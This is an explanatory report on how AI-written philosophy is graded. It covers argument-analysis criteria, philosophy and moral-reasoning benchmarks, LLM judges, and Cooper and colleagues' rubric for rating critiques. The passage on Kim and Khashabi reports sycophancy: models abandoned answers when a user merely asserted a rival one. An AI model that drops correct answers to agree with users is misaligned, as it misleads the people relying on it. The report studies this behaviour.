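# Argument-analysis standards in the grading of AI-written philosophy

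## What does grading AI-written philosophy involve?

Grading AI-written philosophy means scoring philosophical work that a language model has produced, such as an essay, an objection to somebody's view or a verdict on an argument. Most graders appear to use criteria from a single philosophical tradition. Under these criteria, which make up the argument-analysis standard, a text should state its premises, each step should follow from what came before, general claims should survive counterexamples, and the writing should be clear. How widely graders use this standard by default needs to be checked.

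### One argument in four lines

The standard is easiest to see at work on an example. With nine million refugees from East Bengal in need of food and shelter, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries have a duty to give far more than they do. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. It is bad when people suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medicine.
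2. If an act would prevent something bad, and would cost us nothing of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. Giving money to famine relief would prevent some of this suffering and death, and would cost us nothing of comparable moral importance.
4. Therefore, we ought to give money to famine relief.

The first three lines are premises, which a reader has to accept for the argument to establish its conclusion, and the last line is that conclusion. The argument is valid, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines as having a form that makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Anyone who rejects Singer's conclusion therefore has to reject a premise, and Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to his article identifies the general principle in line 2 as the one they have to reject.

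A valid argument can still have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are false. An argument should therefore be sound, which means that it is valid and its premises are true. A sound argument always has a true conclusion. An unsound one may also have a true conclusion by luck, so refuting an argument for a claim does not show that the claim is false.

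Not every good argument aims at validity. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* separates deductive arguments, whose premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, whose premises only give some grounds for it.

Philosophers usually challenge a general principle with a counterexample, a real or imagined case in which the principle fails. For example, Singer's principle implies that a healthy woman has a duty to give a kidney to a stranger who will otherwise die, because her sacrifice, though real, is not comparable to a life. Many people would call her generous if she donated but would not blame her for refusing. Singer generally answers such objections by keeping the principle and rejecting the common reaction. He writes that how people actually judge has no bearing on his conclusion, which must stand "however strange it appears".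 So a counterexample does not refute a principle by itself. Someone has to decide whether to trust the principle or the reaction to the case more, and competent philosophers decide differently.

Some counterexamples work only on one reading of their target. In Singer's example, a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but will get muddy clothes. Under the weaker of his principles, we must prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. A Pomona College lecturer objects in a set of course notes that breaking a promise is morally significant, so a lunch date would cancel the duty to save the child. That is a serious problem if Singer meant to state exactly when the duty exists. But he wrote "if", not "only if". Taken literally, the weaker principle implies nothing about people with lunch plans, and another principle may still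 require them to save the child. A grader must decide how to read the principle before scoring the objection.

An argument reconstruction restates a text's reasoning as numbered premises that lead to a conclusion. The list above is a reconstruction of Singer's prose, and anyone who writes one has to choose how to divide and word the premises. This list and the Pomona College version have three premises, while the *Study Guide* has four because it separates our power to prevent the suffering from the smallness of the sacrifice. Wording affects what the argument requires. Singer's own principle is that we ought to prevent the bad thing, so a reader could accept it and lobby the government instead of donating. Line 2 rules out that response by applying the principle to particular acts. This creates a smaller problem, because a bystander who could reach the drowning child from either bank would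 then have a duty to wade in from both.

### Why there is no answer key

How would anyone score Singer's article if a language model had written it? When a model solves an equation, a grader can compare its answer with the right one, and when it writes code, a programmer can run tests. Most AI testing relies on independently known correct answers, which researchers call ground truth. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) from conference papers published up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one.

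Philosophy mostly consists of what Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call conceptual questions. These are questions for which nobody has realistic access to a ground truth and no method of resolution is widely accepted, but on which people can make progress by considering arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, unlike whether a certain chemical causes cancer or whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true. The distinction has little to do with difficulty. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, but they agree on what would count as a proof. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. Voting theory, for example, includes the mathematical question of whether a given set of axioms is consistent and the conceptual question of which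 properties a voting rule ought to have.

Asking experts for the answers does not help much, because they disagree. In ethics, professional philosophers are split between consequentialists like Singer, who judge acts by their results, and at least two large rival camps. No camp has a majority. A grader who marked Singer's conclusion right or wrong would mostly be showing which camp she belongs to.

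A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so even an answer key to philosophical questions would be of limited help in grading. If we learned that we do have a duty to give, we still wouldn't know whether Singer had shown it. Graders of philosophy therefore tend to score the argument rather than the conclusion, which Cooper and colleagues consider the less contentious task.

### Answering, judging and writing

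People who call a language model good at philosophy may have any of three abilities in mind. One is answering questions about philosophy, such as whether Singer thinks distance weakens the duty to help. Singer explicitly says it does not, and an examiner could write a hundred such questions with an answer key. A model can do well on them by knowing the literature.

Testers also grade how well a model judges other people's arguments. For example, a tester shows the model Singer's argument with the lunch-date objection and asks how much the objection weakens it. Cooper and colleagues study this task using a dataset of short positions and critiques. They score a model by how closely its ratings match those of human experts. A high score therefore means that the model agrees with a few particular people, who may be very good at judging arguments.

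Writing philosophy means producing the argument or the objection in the first place, and producing one that is worth reading.

A grade on one of these abilities does not measure the others. A student can recite every known objection to utilitarianism without being able to say which are any good, and many sharp referees write dull papers. There is some evidence that abilities are uneven in language models too. Models that reason at length before they answer have made rapid progress in mathematics and code. But when Cooper and colleagues compared models from 2025 with and without such reasoning, it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt their judging of critiques, and the differences were generally small. Their best guess is that training on problems with easily checked answers does not carry over to conceptual ones. Newer models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to infer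 philosophical judgment from a mathematics score.

The tasks of writing and judging philosophy are also linked, because a grade for writing is only as reliable as the grader's judgment. When the grader is a language model, its mistakes in judging become errors in the writing scores.

### Marking essays, and what the marks measure

School exams raise the same difficulties. An examiner marking a few hundred essays on the same novel works from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points for each.

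Philosophy teachers use rubrics too. Harrell's *Paper Grading Rubric*, for student papers at Carnegie Mellon University, describes four levels of quality, from excellent to unacceptable, on each of seventeen criteria. An excellent paper presents each premise, as far as possible, as a single statement and supports the controversial premises with further arguments. Its argument is either valid or inductive, with premises that make the thesis likely or plausible. It also answers both obvious and unobvious counterexamples. These requirements are close to a pure argument-analysis standard, although Harrell also wants an original thesis and excludes slang and rhetorical questions from excellent style.

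An LLM judge is a large language model that scores a text, usually with a rubric. Bean and colleagues found LLM judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed and human ratings in 13.0%. One attraction of LLM judges is that they save experts' time. The human experts who worked with Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short critique.

Whoever does the marking, it matters whether a different marker would have given the same score. This inter-rater agreement varies a great deal by subject. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira studied it in *Marking consistency metrics*, using school exams in England from the summer of 2017. Exam boards slip answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's pile, typically about one in twenty, and compare the two marks. From some 16 million such comparisons, the researchers estimated the probability that a candidate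 would receive the "definitive" grade, the one that follows from the senior examiners' marks. It was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature.

In every qualification, the chance of receiving a grade within one grade of the definitive grade was above 0.95, so the 0.52 figure is less alarming than it sounds. Carelessness doesn't fully explain that figure because, as Rhead and colleagues point out, an answer may deserve more than one legitimate mark, while the boards record only one. Philosophy essays are presumably closer to English than to mathematics in this respect.

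Even high agreement would not show that the marks measured philosophical quality. If the examiners had marked the English essays by counting words, they would have agreed perfectly, but the marks would have measured length. A score has construct validity if it measures the quality its designers want to measure. The term comes from psychological testing and is unrelated to the validity of an argument. Philosophical quality is surely a construct, meaning a quality that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be measured directly.

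Testers have two standard checks of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Scores should rise and fall with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity), and they should not simply follow measures of something else, such as length or fluency (discriminant validity). Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed contained any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. The convergent check is hard to apply to philosophy because there is no second measure that everyone already trusts.

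### The tradition behind the standard

The argument-analysis standard uses the criteria of analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking departments. Analytic philosophers value explicit argument, clarity and work on one problem at a time, but they disagree about method. Some translate arguments into formal logic or probability theory. Others rely on imagined cases like Singer's pond. Still others prefer surveys or neuroscience, and suspect that we mainly learn about our own reactions from the pond. Many analytic philosophers greatly admire Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, in which he seldom set out premises and a conclusion.

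Philosophers have also wanted philosophy to change how the reader lives, as the Stoics did, to describe experience from a first-person perspective, or to expose where a moral idea came from and whom it served. More than two thousand years before Singer, the Chinese philosopher Mencius used the image of a child in danger to illustrate an inborn human compassion, as *Of drowning children near and far I* (2015) recounts.

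A grader who applied Harrell's rubric to Mencius would look for his premises. That may be a fair demand to make of any philosopher, but it may also miss what Mencius was doing. This raises two questions about the argument-analysis standard: what good philosophical work it leaves out or marks down, and whether it has any merit besides being easy to check a text against.

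## Which standards are in use today?

Until recently, there were few standards to survey. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, lists Project Gutenberg, the free online library of out-of-copyright books, in its table of philosophy benchmarks. According to the review, Gutenberg has 75,000 digitised works but no set tasks. Researchers can build a test from such a library, but they still have to decide what counts as a good answer.

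By late 2026 several instruments involved that decision. Few are only about philosophy, and some come from researchers who mainly wanted to measure something else, such as flattery or the quality of personal advice. If researchers with such different aims all ask about premises and support when they score reasoning, it is reasonable to consider the argument-analysis standard the default.

### Exams with an answer key

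The simplest instruments are exams in which the model chooses an option or gives a short answer. Examples include Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions that experts from many fields wrote for language models, and MMLU, an older benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The grader compares the model's answer with a stored one and does not score the reasoning, so clear premises and valid steps earn nothing unless they lead to the right answer.

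*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) reproduces a typical MMLU question, which asks what fallacy someone commits by responding to your argument with "Yeah, right. Like that's ever going to happen". The options are appeal to indignation, appeal to spite, horse laugh and *tu quoque*. The textbook answer is horse laugh, which means dismissing an argument by ridiculing it. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, went through the options, objected that "horse laugh" isn't a standard term for a fallacy, and chose appeal to indignation. The objection has some merit but gets no credit. The question tests whether a model knows the vocabulary of argument analysis, and the grader doesn't apply argument analysis to the model's own reasoning.

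Some newer benchmarks test more than vocabulary. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that judges who read the same statutes and precedents can reach different judgments because they hold different views about what law is and where it comes from. One of the benchmark's two tasks tests whether a model understands such views, and the other tests whether it can apply them in legal reasoning. Reasoning within somebody else's outlook is a philosophical skill that a validity check would miss, since a valid argument can still be one that no legal positivist would make.

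*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) has at least twenty questions with labels from logic, such as modal logic, syllogistic logic and argumentation, although it covers literary and linguistic analysis and one might expect interpretation to matter even more in literary studies.

### Recovering arguments from an encyclopedia

Tests of moral reasoning often ignore arguments for a different reason. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* and report that most moral benchmarks measure what a model values. These benchmarks compare the model's preferences with those people express in surveys, or in exercises such as the Moral Machine, which asks whom a driverless car should spare. But a model might share all our preferences and still be unable to derive a verdict from a principle. Benchmarks that do concern reasoning usually base their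 scores on the final verdict.

The researchers therefore built a small benchmark around argument reconstruction, using the articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a standard reference work. A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted the arguments that these articles survey and rewrote each one as explicit premises and a conclusion. Expert review then removed about a third of them because the paraphrase was unfaithful, the premises didn't support the conclusion, or the conclusion was trivial given the premises. Each remaining argument became up to two questions. In a "forward" question, the model is given the premises and has to supply the conclusion. In a "backward" question, it is given the conclusion and has to supply the premises. Normally it is also given the relevant passage of the encyclopedia.

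An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares each claim in the model's answer with each claim in the reference version and decides which pairs match. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's claims that match something in the reference. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference claims that the model found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The researchers illustrate their prompts with Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. The machine would guarantee us maximum pleasure and no pain, but would cut us off from reality. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse to plug in. It isn't, so the expected conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value. If a model lists this conclusion and three others, its recall is 1, its precision is 1/4, and its F1 is 0.4. The other three count as errors, even though they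 might also follow from the premises and might be more interesting.

The version in the prompts has a third premise, that refusing is rational because friendship, knowledge and achievement are valuable independently of the pleasure they produce. This premise entails the conclusion by itself, so the other two are unnecessary, and hedonists would reject it. A philosophy teacher would probably say the argument begs the question. But under F1 scoring, a model that left the premise out would lose recall.

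Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on average over three runs. Every model scored higher on recovering premises than on recovering conclusions, by about 0.08 on average. Naming the moral theory, defining its concepts or supplying the whole article made little difference.

Kierans and colleagues showed that much of the shortfall in those scores came from the format. They read one model's reasoning traces and found that it lost points for listing too many conclusions, stating a more general conclusion than the reference did, or sometimes splitting a compound claim in two. If the reference says that deception and breaking promises are wrong, and the model gives "deception is wrong" and "breaking promises is wrong" as separate claims, the judge may match neither and award zero.

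In follow-up experiments with five models, the most effective change was telling the model how many premises to find. On these backward questions, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.51 to 0.66 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.52 to 0.68. A short preamble explaining what counts as an argument raised some models' scores by about 0.1 in the condition where it helped most. Asking for only the most likely conclusion helped GPT-5.1 but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.20. With the most favourable format for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, but these scores are generous because the researchers picked each format after seeing the results. Under one fixed set of instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 kept a lead of about 0.09.

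Removing the encyclopedia passage from forward questions barely lowered performance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 0.13 to 0.27. The arguments are famous, and the models can evidently recall them without the passage. So the benchmark partly measures recall of the literature, as an exam does.

All the reference arguments came from a single model, so a different but equally good reading of the same passage could lose points. The judge agreed only moderately with the human who checked it, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52. A kappa of 0 means that two graders agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. There is also no human baseline, so nobody knows what a professional philosopher would score.

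The benchmark takes its format of premises and conclusion from the argument-analysis standard, but it scores resemblance to a stored reconstruction instead of grading by that standard. Kierans and colleagues themselves note that such a score can't capture whether an inference is valid.

### Rubrics for arguments in general

Researchers use criteria closer to the standard when they ask an LLM judge how good a piece of reasoning is. Kim and Khashabi used such a judge in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a rival one from another model. To find out whether good reasoning explained why models changed their answers, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 319 pairs of original and rival arguments.

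The judge's prompt has five categories, each worth one to five points: clarity and precision, plausibility of the premises, logical coherence, evidence, and depth. For top marks, a text must define its key terms and use them consistently, rest on premises that are widely accepted or well defended, draw conclusions that follow "irrefutably", and address potential counterarguments. The prompt is very close to Harrell's rubric for philosophy students, but it gives no points for an original thesis and is stricter about inductive arguments. Harrell accepts a good inductive argument, whereas a judge who took "irrefutably" literally could give it at most four out of five for coherence.

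Rival arguments that changed a model's mind scored on average 0.89 points out of 25 higher than the original, and those that failed scored 2.58 points lower. The differences varied widely from pair to pair, though, and quality was clearly not the only influence on persuasion. A user who merely asserted that the answer should be C changed the models' minds 84.5% of the time, against 56.1% for a user who gave a full chain of reasoning. The models did best when they judged the two arguments side by side, where the rate at which they abandoned wrong answers exceeded the rate at which they abandoned right ones by the largest margin, 24.6 percentage points. These models were from 2024 and 2025, but the result is a reason to have a model judge arguments between third parties rather than arguments against itself.

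Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, designed a more elaborate test for moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. A model first gives its verdict and its reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identifies the pattern of argument that the reasons follow, such as an argument from consequences or from analogy. Each pattern comes with critical questions, which Claude rewords to fit the dilemma. For an argument by analogy, an obvious one would be whether the two cases are really alike. The model answers the questions, and two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score its defence from one to three on each of three criteria:

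- acceptability: whether it is reasonable to believe the claims
- relevance: whether the premises bear on the conclusion
- sufficiency: whether the claims together give enough reason to accept the conclusion

The judges score each answer separately and then the defence as a whole. A utilitarian and a believer in absolute duties can both get full marks. The criteria come from the philosopher Trudy Govier. They are for real-world arguments and don't require validity, so an inductive argument can also get full marks.

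Nine models defended their verdicts on 200 dilemmas. Their defences failed on at least one criterion in 18.2% of the scored cases, but almost never on relevance. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed 89.6% of the time, but because failures are rare, two judges who each failed 18.2% of the defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. The judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were also among the nine models tested. GPT-5.4's defences failed in 1.0% of cases, the best record of the nine, and Claude's in 54.8%, the worst. Favouritism doesn't explain Claude's result, since both judges failed Claude's defences on overall sufficiency about equally often.

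The weak defences were about as long as the strong ones but contained more hedging. In defences with low scores for sufficiency on individual questions, markers of possibility such as "might" made up about 1.3% of words, against 0.9% in the rest, and expressions of self-doubt were also more common. Models mostly qualified their earlier claims and rarely contradicted them. Henselmans and colleagues point out that their rubric detects when a claim has become narrower but not whether the narrowing was justified. For example, a model that argues that we all have a duty to give to famine relief, and under questioning restricts the duty to people with money to spare, could lose marks for a change that many philosophers would consider an improvement.

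Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) use a much simpler judge in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* to test whether adapting models' advice to users' values weakens its logic. The model writes two to four sentences recommending a course of action, and GPT-4o scores them from one to five. The criteria are whether the recommendation follows from the stated reason, whether that reason uses facts from the user's situation, whether the advice is feasible, and whether it deals with the main trade-off. Poole and Jahanbakhsh based these criteria on Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model of argument, though the prompt doesn't mention warrants, backing or rebuttals, which are three of Toulmin's six parts.

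Under the prompt, the judge must also ignore whether it agrees with the advice, and check whether it would give the same score if the reasoning supported a different stance. This may not have worked. Advice that appealed to values such as achievement and power scored 3.68, against 3.86 for advice that appealed to values such as care and tradition. The model had received the same kind of instructions in both cases, and the researchers suspect that the judge was partly marking down the values. They also had 52 people rate a sample of the responses using the same rubric. Kappa was 0.21 between judge and human, and only 0.10 between two humans. The researchers count it in the judge's favour that it agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. But human agreement was so close to chance that the raters may not have shared much of a standard for the judge to match.

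Other graders use a list of criteria. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) examines MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas. Its criteria are weighted by importance, and an automated judge decides yes or no whether a response fulfils each one. A model's score therefore depends on which considerations the people who wrote the criteria thought of. The best models captured 89% of the human considerations in one test. The paper also examines whether models raise relevant considerations that the human rubric omits, which would earn no credit under the original rubric.

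*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 tasks from 33 earlier datasets on argumentation. Most tasks ask for a label, such as whether one statement supports or attacks another, or whether an argument's quality is low, medium or high. When a model has to write a counterargument, the scoring program measures how similar its meaning is to that of a stored text. Ajjour and colleagues use this measure "despite its limitations", which matter a good deal for philosophy because a counterargument nobody had thought of before would probably score worse than a competent paraphrase of the stored one.

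### A system that records its reasons

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) presents Pensatura, a system whose design includes argument analysis. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, two philosophers who moved into the technology industry, have built a working prototype. Pensatura coordinates AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments, examine objections and assemble an answer to a philosophical question. It keeps the results so that later inquiries can use or challenge them. For now it covers philosophical questions about AI research, and it processes around two billion tokens (word fragments) a day.

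Each argument in Pensatura's record states its premises, taken jointly, and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. In Singer's argument about famine relief, for example, the principle that we should prevent bad things when doing so requires little sacrifice supports giving money only in combination with the fact that giving money prevents suffering. The support claim would be that the argument is valid, or that it is a good inductive one. This claim is a separate entry with its own grounds and objections, so a critic can accept every premise and still dispute that together they support the conclusion.

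For arguments in formal logic, Pensatura uses Lean, a program that checks mechanically whether each step of a proof follows. This is the purest form of the argument-analysis standard in use, but it covers only part of that standard. Lean would accept the argument about golden toasters. It doesn't check whether a premise is true, or whether the formal version captures what the English meant. Most of the dispute over Singer's argument is about what has "comparable moral importance", and a formal proof would take that phrase as given. The prototype also has tools for assessing probabilities.

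Besides checking arguments, Pensatura has two features that a historian of philosophy would welcome. It keeps rival interpretations of a text alongside the sources they rest on, and it separates improvements to an argument from what the author actually argued.

Clay wants "philosophy on demand", meaning judgment that is good enough, and available quickly enough, to inform important decisions. His example is an AI laboratory that has to decide how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own evaluations. In his introduction to Clay's post, Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, questions the "answer-based conception of philosophy" at the core of the project, and worries about its drive for efficiency and about what such technology might replace. He doesn't develop the objection there, but he might think that part of the point of philosophy is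 what happens to the person who thinks a question through, which an answer on request leaves out, however good its premises are. Clay could reply that the laboratory has to decide either way, and would do better with good reasons than without them. That seems right about the laboratory, but it doesn't show that philosophy in general is a way of supplying answers. Weinberg still calls the project a fascinating experiment if it comes close to working.

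Clay and Ontiveros haven't settled how to grade the results. Clay asks philosophers to help define the system's quality goals and work out when its philosophy would count as a success.

### How far "default" is justified

The table compares these instruments and Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated critiques. Newer and larger models generally do better on that dataset.

| Instrument | What the AI produces | Who or what grades it | What earns credit |
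|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam | A choice or a short answer | An answer key | Matching the stored answer |
| Cooper and colleagues | Ratings of critiques | Comparison with experts' ratings | Closeness to the experts |
| Kierans and colleagues | Missing premises or conclusions | An LLM judge with reference arguments | Overlap with the reference |
| Kim and Khashabi | Reasoning for a multiple-choice answer | An LLM judge | Clarity, plausible premises, coherence, evidence, depth |
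| Henselmans and colleagues | A defence of a moral verdict | Two LLM judges, with humans settling disagreements | Acceptability, relevance, sufficiency |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Two to four sentences of advice | An LLM judge | Advice that follows from its reasons, is feasible and faces the trade-off |
| MoReBench | A response to a moral dilemma | An LLM judge with weighted criteria | Meeting the listed criteria |
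| Ajjour and colleagues | Labels and short arguments | Stored labels and texts | Matching or resembling them |
| Pensatura | A record of arguments and an answer | Lean, for formal arguments only | Valid steps; the rest is undecided |

These instruments are not a random sample, so counting rows would prove little. A rival standard might also appear in two places this report has not checked. One is the system cards that AI companies published with their new models in 2026, any of which might report a philosophy evaluation. The other is grading schemes designed to credit interpretation, originality or the formation of new concepts. The general rubrics of Kim and Khashabi, Henselmans and colleagues, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh award no points for these.

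Answers to questions are usually graded by standards other than argument analysis. Exams use answer keys, and in ethics the usual standard is agreement with human values, if Kierans and colleagues are right about the field.

The claim is strongest for judging arguments. Three groups of researchers, working on flattery, accountability and personal advice rather than on grading philosophy, each had to tell a model what good reasoning is. All three asked whether the reasons are credible or grounded in the facts and whether they support the conclusion. This shared standard is looser than a logic textbook's, since only Kim and Khashabi ask for conclusions that follow irrefutably.

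For writing philosophy, "default" is a reasonable guess. The same rubrics score model-written texts, but only explanations of exam answers, defences of verdicts and a few sentences of advice. None of the instruments in the table grades a complete philosophical essay.

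## How does a detailed argument rubric work?

The dataset by Cooper and colleagues has by far the most detailed rubric of those instruments. Human experts use the rubric to score short critiques, and their scores are the standard for evaluating models that judge the same critiques. The rubric has no instructions for grading a whole essay.

### What the experts rated

The paper is dated September 2025, but the preprint only appeared in July 2026. It describes 951 critiques of 442 positions. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. The group's announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, explains that a position can be any statement or argument, from one line to an essay of many pages. The topics include ethics, politics, AI safety and decision theory (the study of rational choice). Twenty-four positions come from transcripts of competitive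 debates.

Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, and Emery Cooper supplied 946 of them. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how much it agrees with her, though the group also tested how closely the other raters agreed with her and with one another.

The rubric is several pages long, which helps explain why, according to the announcement, a single rating sometimes takes more than half an hour. Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1: centrality, strength, correctness, clarity, dead weight, single issue, and an overall score.

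### How much of the position falls

Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims under attack. The rater assumes the critique is right about those claims and estimates how much of the position would then fail. Singer's argument about famine relief depends entirely on its general principle, so a critique of that principle has a centrality of 1. A critique arguing that going without shelter isn't bad would have a centrality close to 0, because it wouldn't affect Singer's case for sending food and medicine.

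The numbers in between are meant fairly literally. If a position is a single statement, a centrality of *p* means that refuting the attacked claims would lower a reader's belief in it from complete belief to 1 − *p*. If it is an argument, refuting them would remove a proportion *p* of its force. In the rubric's example, a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either one would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. Disproving X lowers Z's chance to 50%, a loss of 25 points out of 75, so the centrality is about one third.

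Strength is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. A score of 1 means that it refutes them completely, 0.5 that it weakens them substantially, and 0 that it leaves them as they were. Raters score the reasons and ignore the tone, so "X is wrong for these reasons" and "X may be wrong for these reasons" have the same strength. Appeals to authority have a strength of 0, such as objecting to dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, by pointing out that most philosophers reject it. Pointing out that a claim lacks support also adds little strength, unless the claim was suspicious to begin with.

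Multiplying a critique's centrality score by its strength score gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. For example, a critique that scores 0.5 on both refutes a quarter of the position.

The product of centrality and strength is meant to stay the same when a critic adds a bad objection to a good one. Suppose one critic attacks only claim X, which carries half the weight of the position, and refutes it. Her critique has a centrality of 0.5 and a strength of 1, so the product is 0.5. Another critic refutes X in the same way but also attacks claim Y, which carries the other half, and fails. His centrality is 1 because he attacked the whole position, but his strength is 0.5 because he refuted only half of it, so the product is still 0.5. The rubric penalizes his failed objection separately, under correctness.

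The one exception is for additions that change what the critique means. Cooper and colleagues found this problem in critiques by language models, which sometimes follow a correct point with text that shows a misunderstanding of it. In one case, a model made a correct objection and then added an example so wrong that the critique would have been clearer without it. The raters disagreed about how much credit the objection still deserved.

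### Why only the product counts

Strength and centrality are easy to define separately but often hard to tell apart in practice. Cooper and colleagues give an example about approval voting, in which voters may approve as many candidates as they like. A critic says that approval voting fails a certain criterion, that the criterion is extremely important, and that approval voting is therefore bad. Suppose approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion isn't important at all.

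One rater takes the critic to be attacking the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion. That claim is central, but the critic has done almost nothing to refute it, so the rater gives a centrality of 1 and a strength of, say, 0.1. Another rater takes the target to be the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion. The critic has refuted that claim completely, but it hardly matters, so this rater gives a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. The raters agree about everything that is wrong with the critique, and the product of centrality and strength is 0.1 for both, but comparing the two scores separately would suggest that they disagree almost totally.

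Cooper and colleagues found so many such cases that they stopped trying to settle disagreements about either score alone. They also grade models using only the product of the two scores. They kept the separate scores in the rubric because raters found them useful for thinking a critique through and for understanding one another's ratings.

### Whose reading of the position?

Before scoring, raters have to decide what the position claims, and they are supposed to read it fairly literally. If the position is only that one voting system is more resistant to tactical voting than another, the objection that the first system tends to elect extremists gets a centrality of 0, because the position doesn't include the claim that the system is better overall.

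When a position is ambiguous, raters give the most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. The Pomona College lecturer's lunch-date objection would therefore get a low score, because it fails on the literal reading of Singer's principle. To score well, a critic has to refute every reasonable version of the position, which protects authors who write loosely.

Raters also have to guess what the author already knew. Suppose the position recommends a policy because of one advantage, and the critic replies that the policy could have downsides but names none. Everyone already knows that policies can have downsides, including people who found the original argument convincing, so the rubric treats the point as "priced in" and suggests a strength of 0. But raters shouldn't mark a critique down because they have heard it before. The rater is supposed to imagine somebody who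 hasn't yet thought of any objections, and ask how much this one should change that person's view.

### The other scores

Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. When raters are unsure about a claim, they use their own degree of belief in it. A critique made up of accurate quibbles may have perfect correctness but no strength. A critique may also have full strength despite low correctness, if its opening sentence refutes the position and the rest is nonsense. Correctness limits strength only in that a critique with nothing correct in it has no strength.

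Raters are supposed to score clarity by how precisely they can pin down what a critique means after making an effort. Ease of reading matters little, so a dense but rigorous proof would normally get a 1. A critique gets about 0.8 if it has some real ambiguities, 0.5 if a reader can make out only its general direction, and 0 if it is nearly impossible to interpret.

Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing, so a low score is good. The rubric's example is complaining that a position "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue" without saying which ones. An extra sentence of explanation doesn't count as dead weight, and neither does a bad argument, because it is at least an attempt to contribute.

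The single issue score is 1 if the critique concentrates on one objection and 0 if it clearly makes two or more independent ones. It seems to describe the critique rather than measure its quality, since a critic with two good objections has presumably done better than a critic with one. The instructions for the overall score don't mention it.

Raters calculate the overall score by multiplying strength by centrality and then adjusting the result. Insight and good writing might lift a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. Errors and padding can lower a score by more, so a perfect refutation in a confused, rambling text might get only 0.5. A critique that gets 0.5 should normally pose a significant problem for the position and have no extremely obvious answer.

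In one example, Cooper herself gave a middling rating to a critique of a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critic argues that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners shouldn't override it even for the sake of equality. Cooper rated the critique's centrality 1, because the whole proposal fails if the critic is right, but its strength only 0.5. She rated its correctness 0.87 and its clarity 1, and found no dead weight and only one issue. Her overall rating was 0.45, slightly below the product of centrality and strength.

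### Aunt Dahlia and the is-ought problem

Philosophers since David Hume have doubted that anyone can derive a claim about what ought to be done from purely factual premises. One position in the dataset claims to do it, with the help of two characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories and the woman one of them is forever trying not to marry. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
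2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. If it works, we have derived an "ought" from facts about what somebody believes and how reliable she is.

According to the failed critique, the argument is valid but never moves from facts to values, because line 1 already contains an "ought". This objection fails because line 1 only reports a belief. A historian who writes that the Aztecs believed they ought to feed the sun has not said that anybody ought to feed the sun, and someone with no moral views could accept what she wrote.

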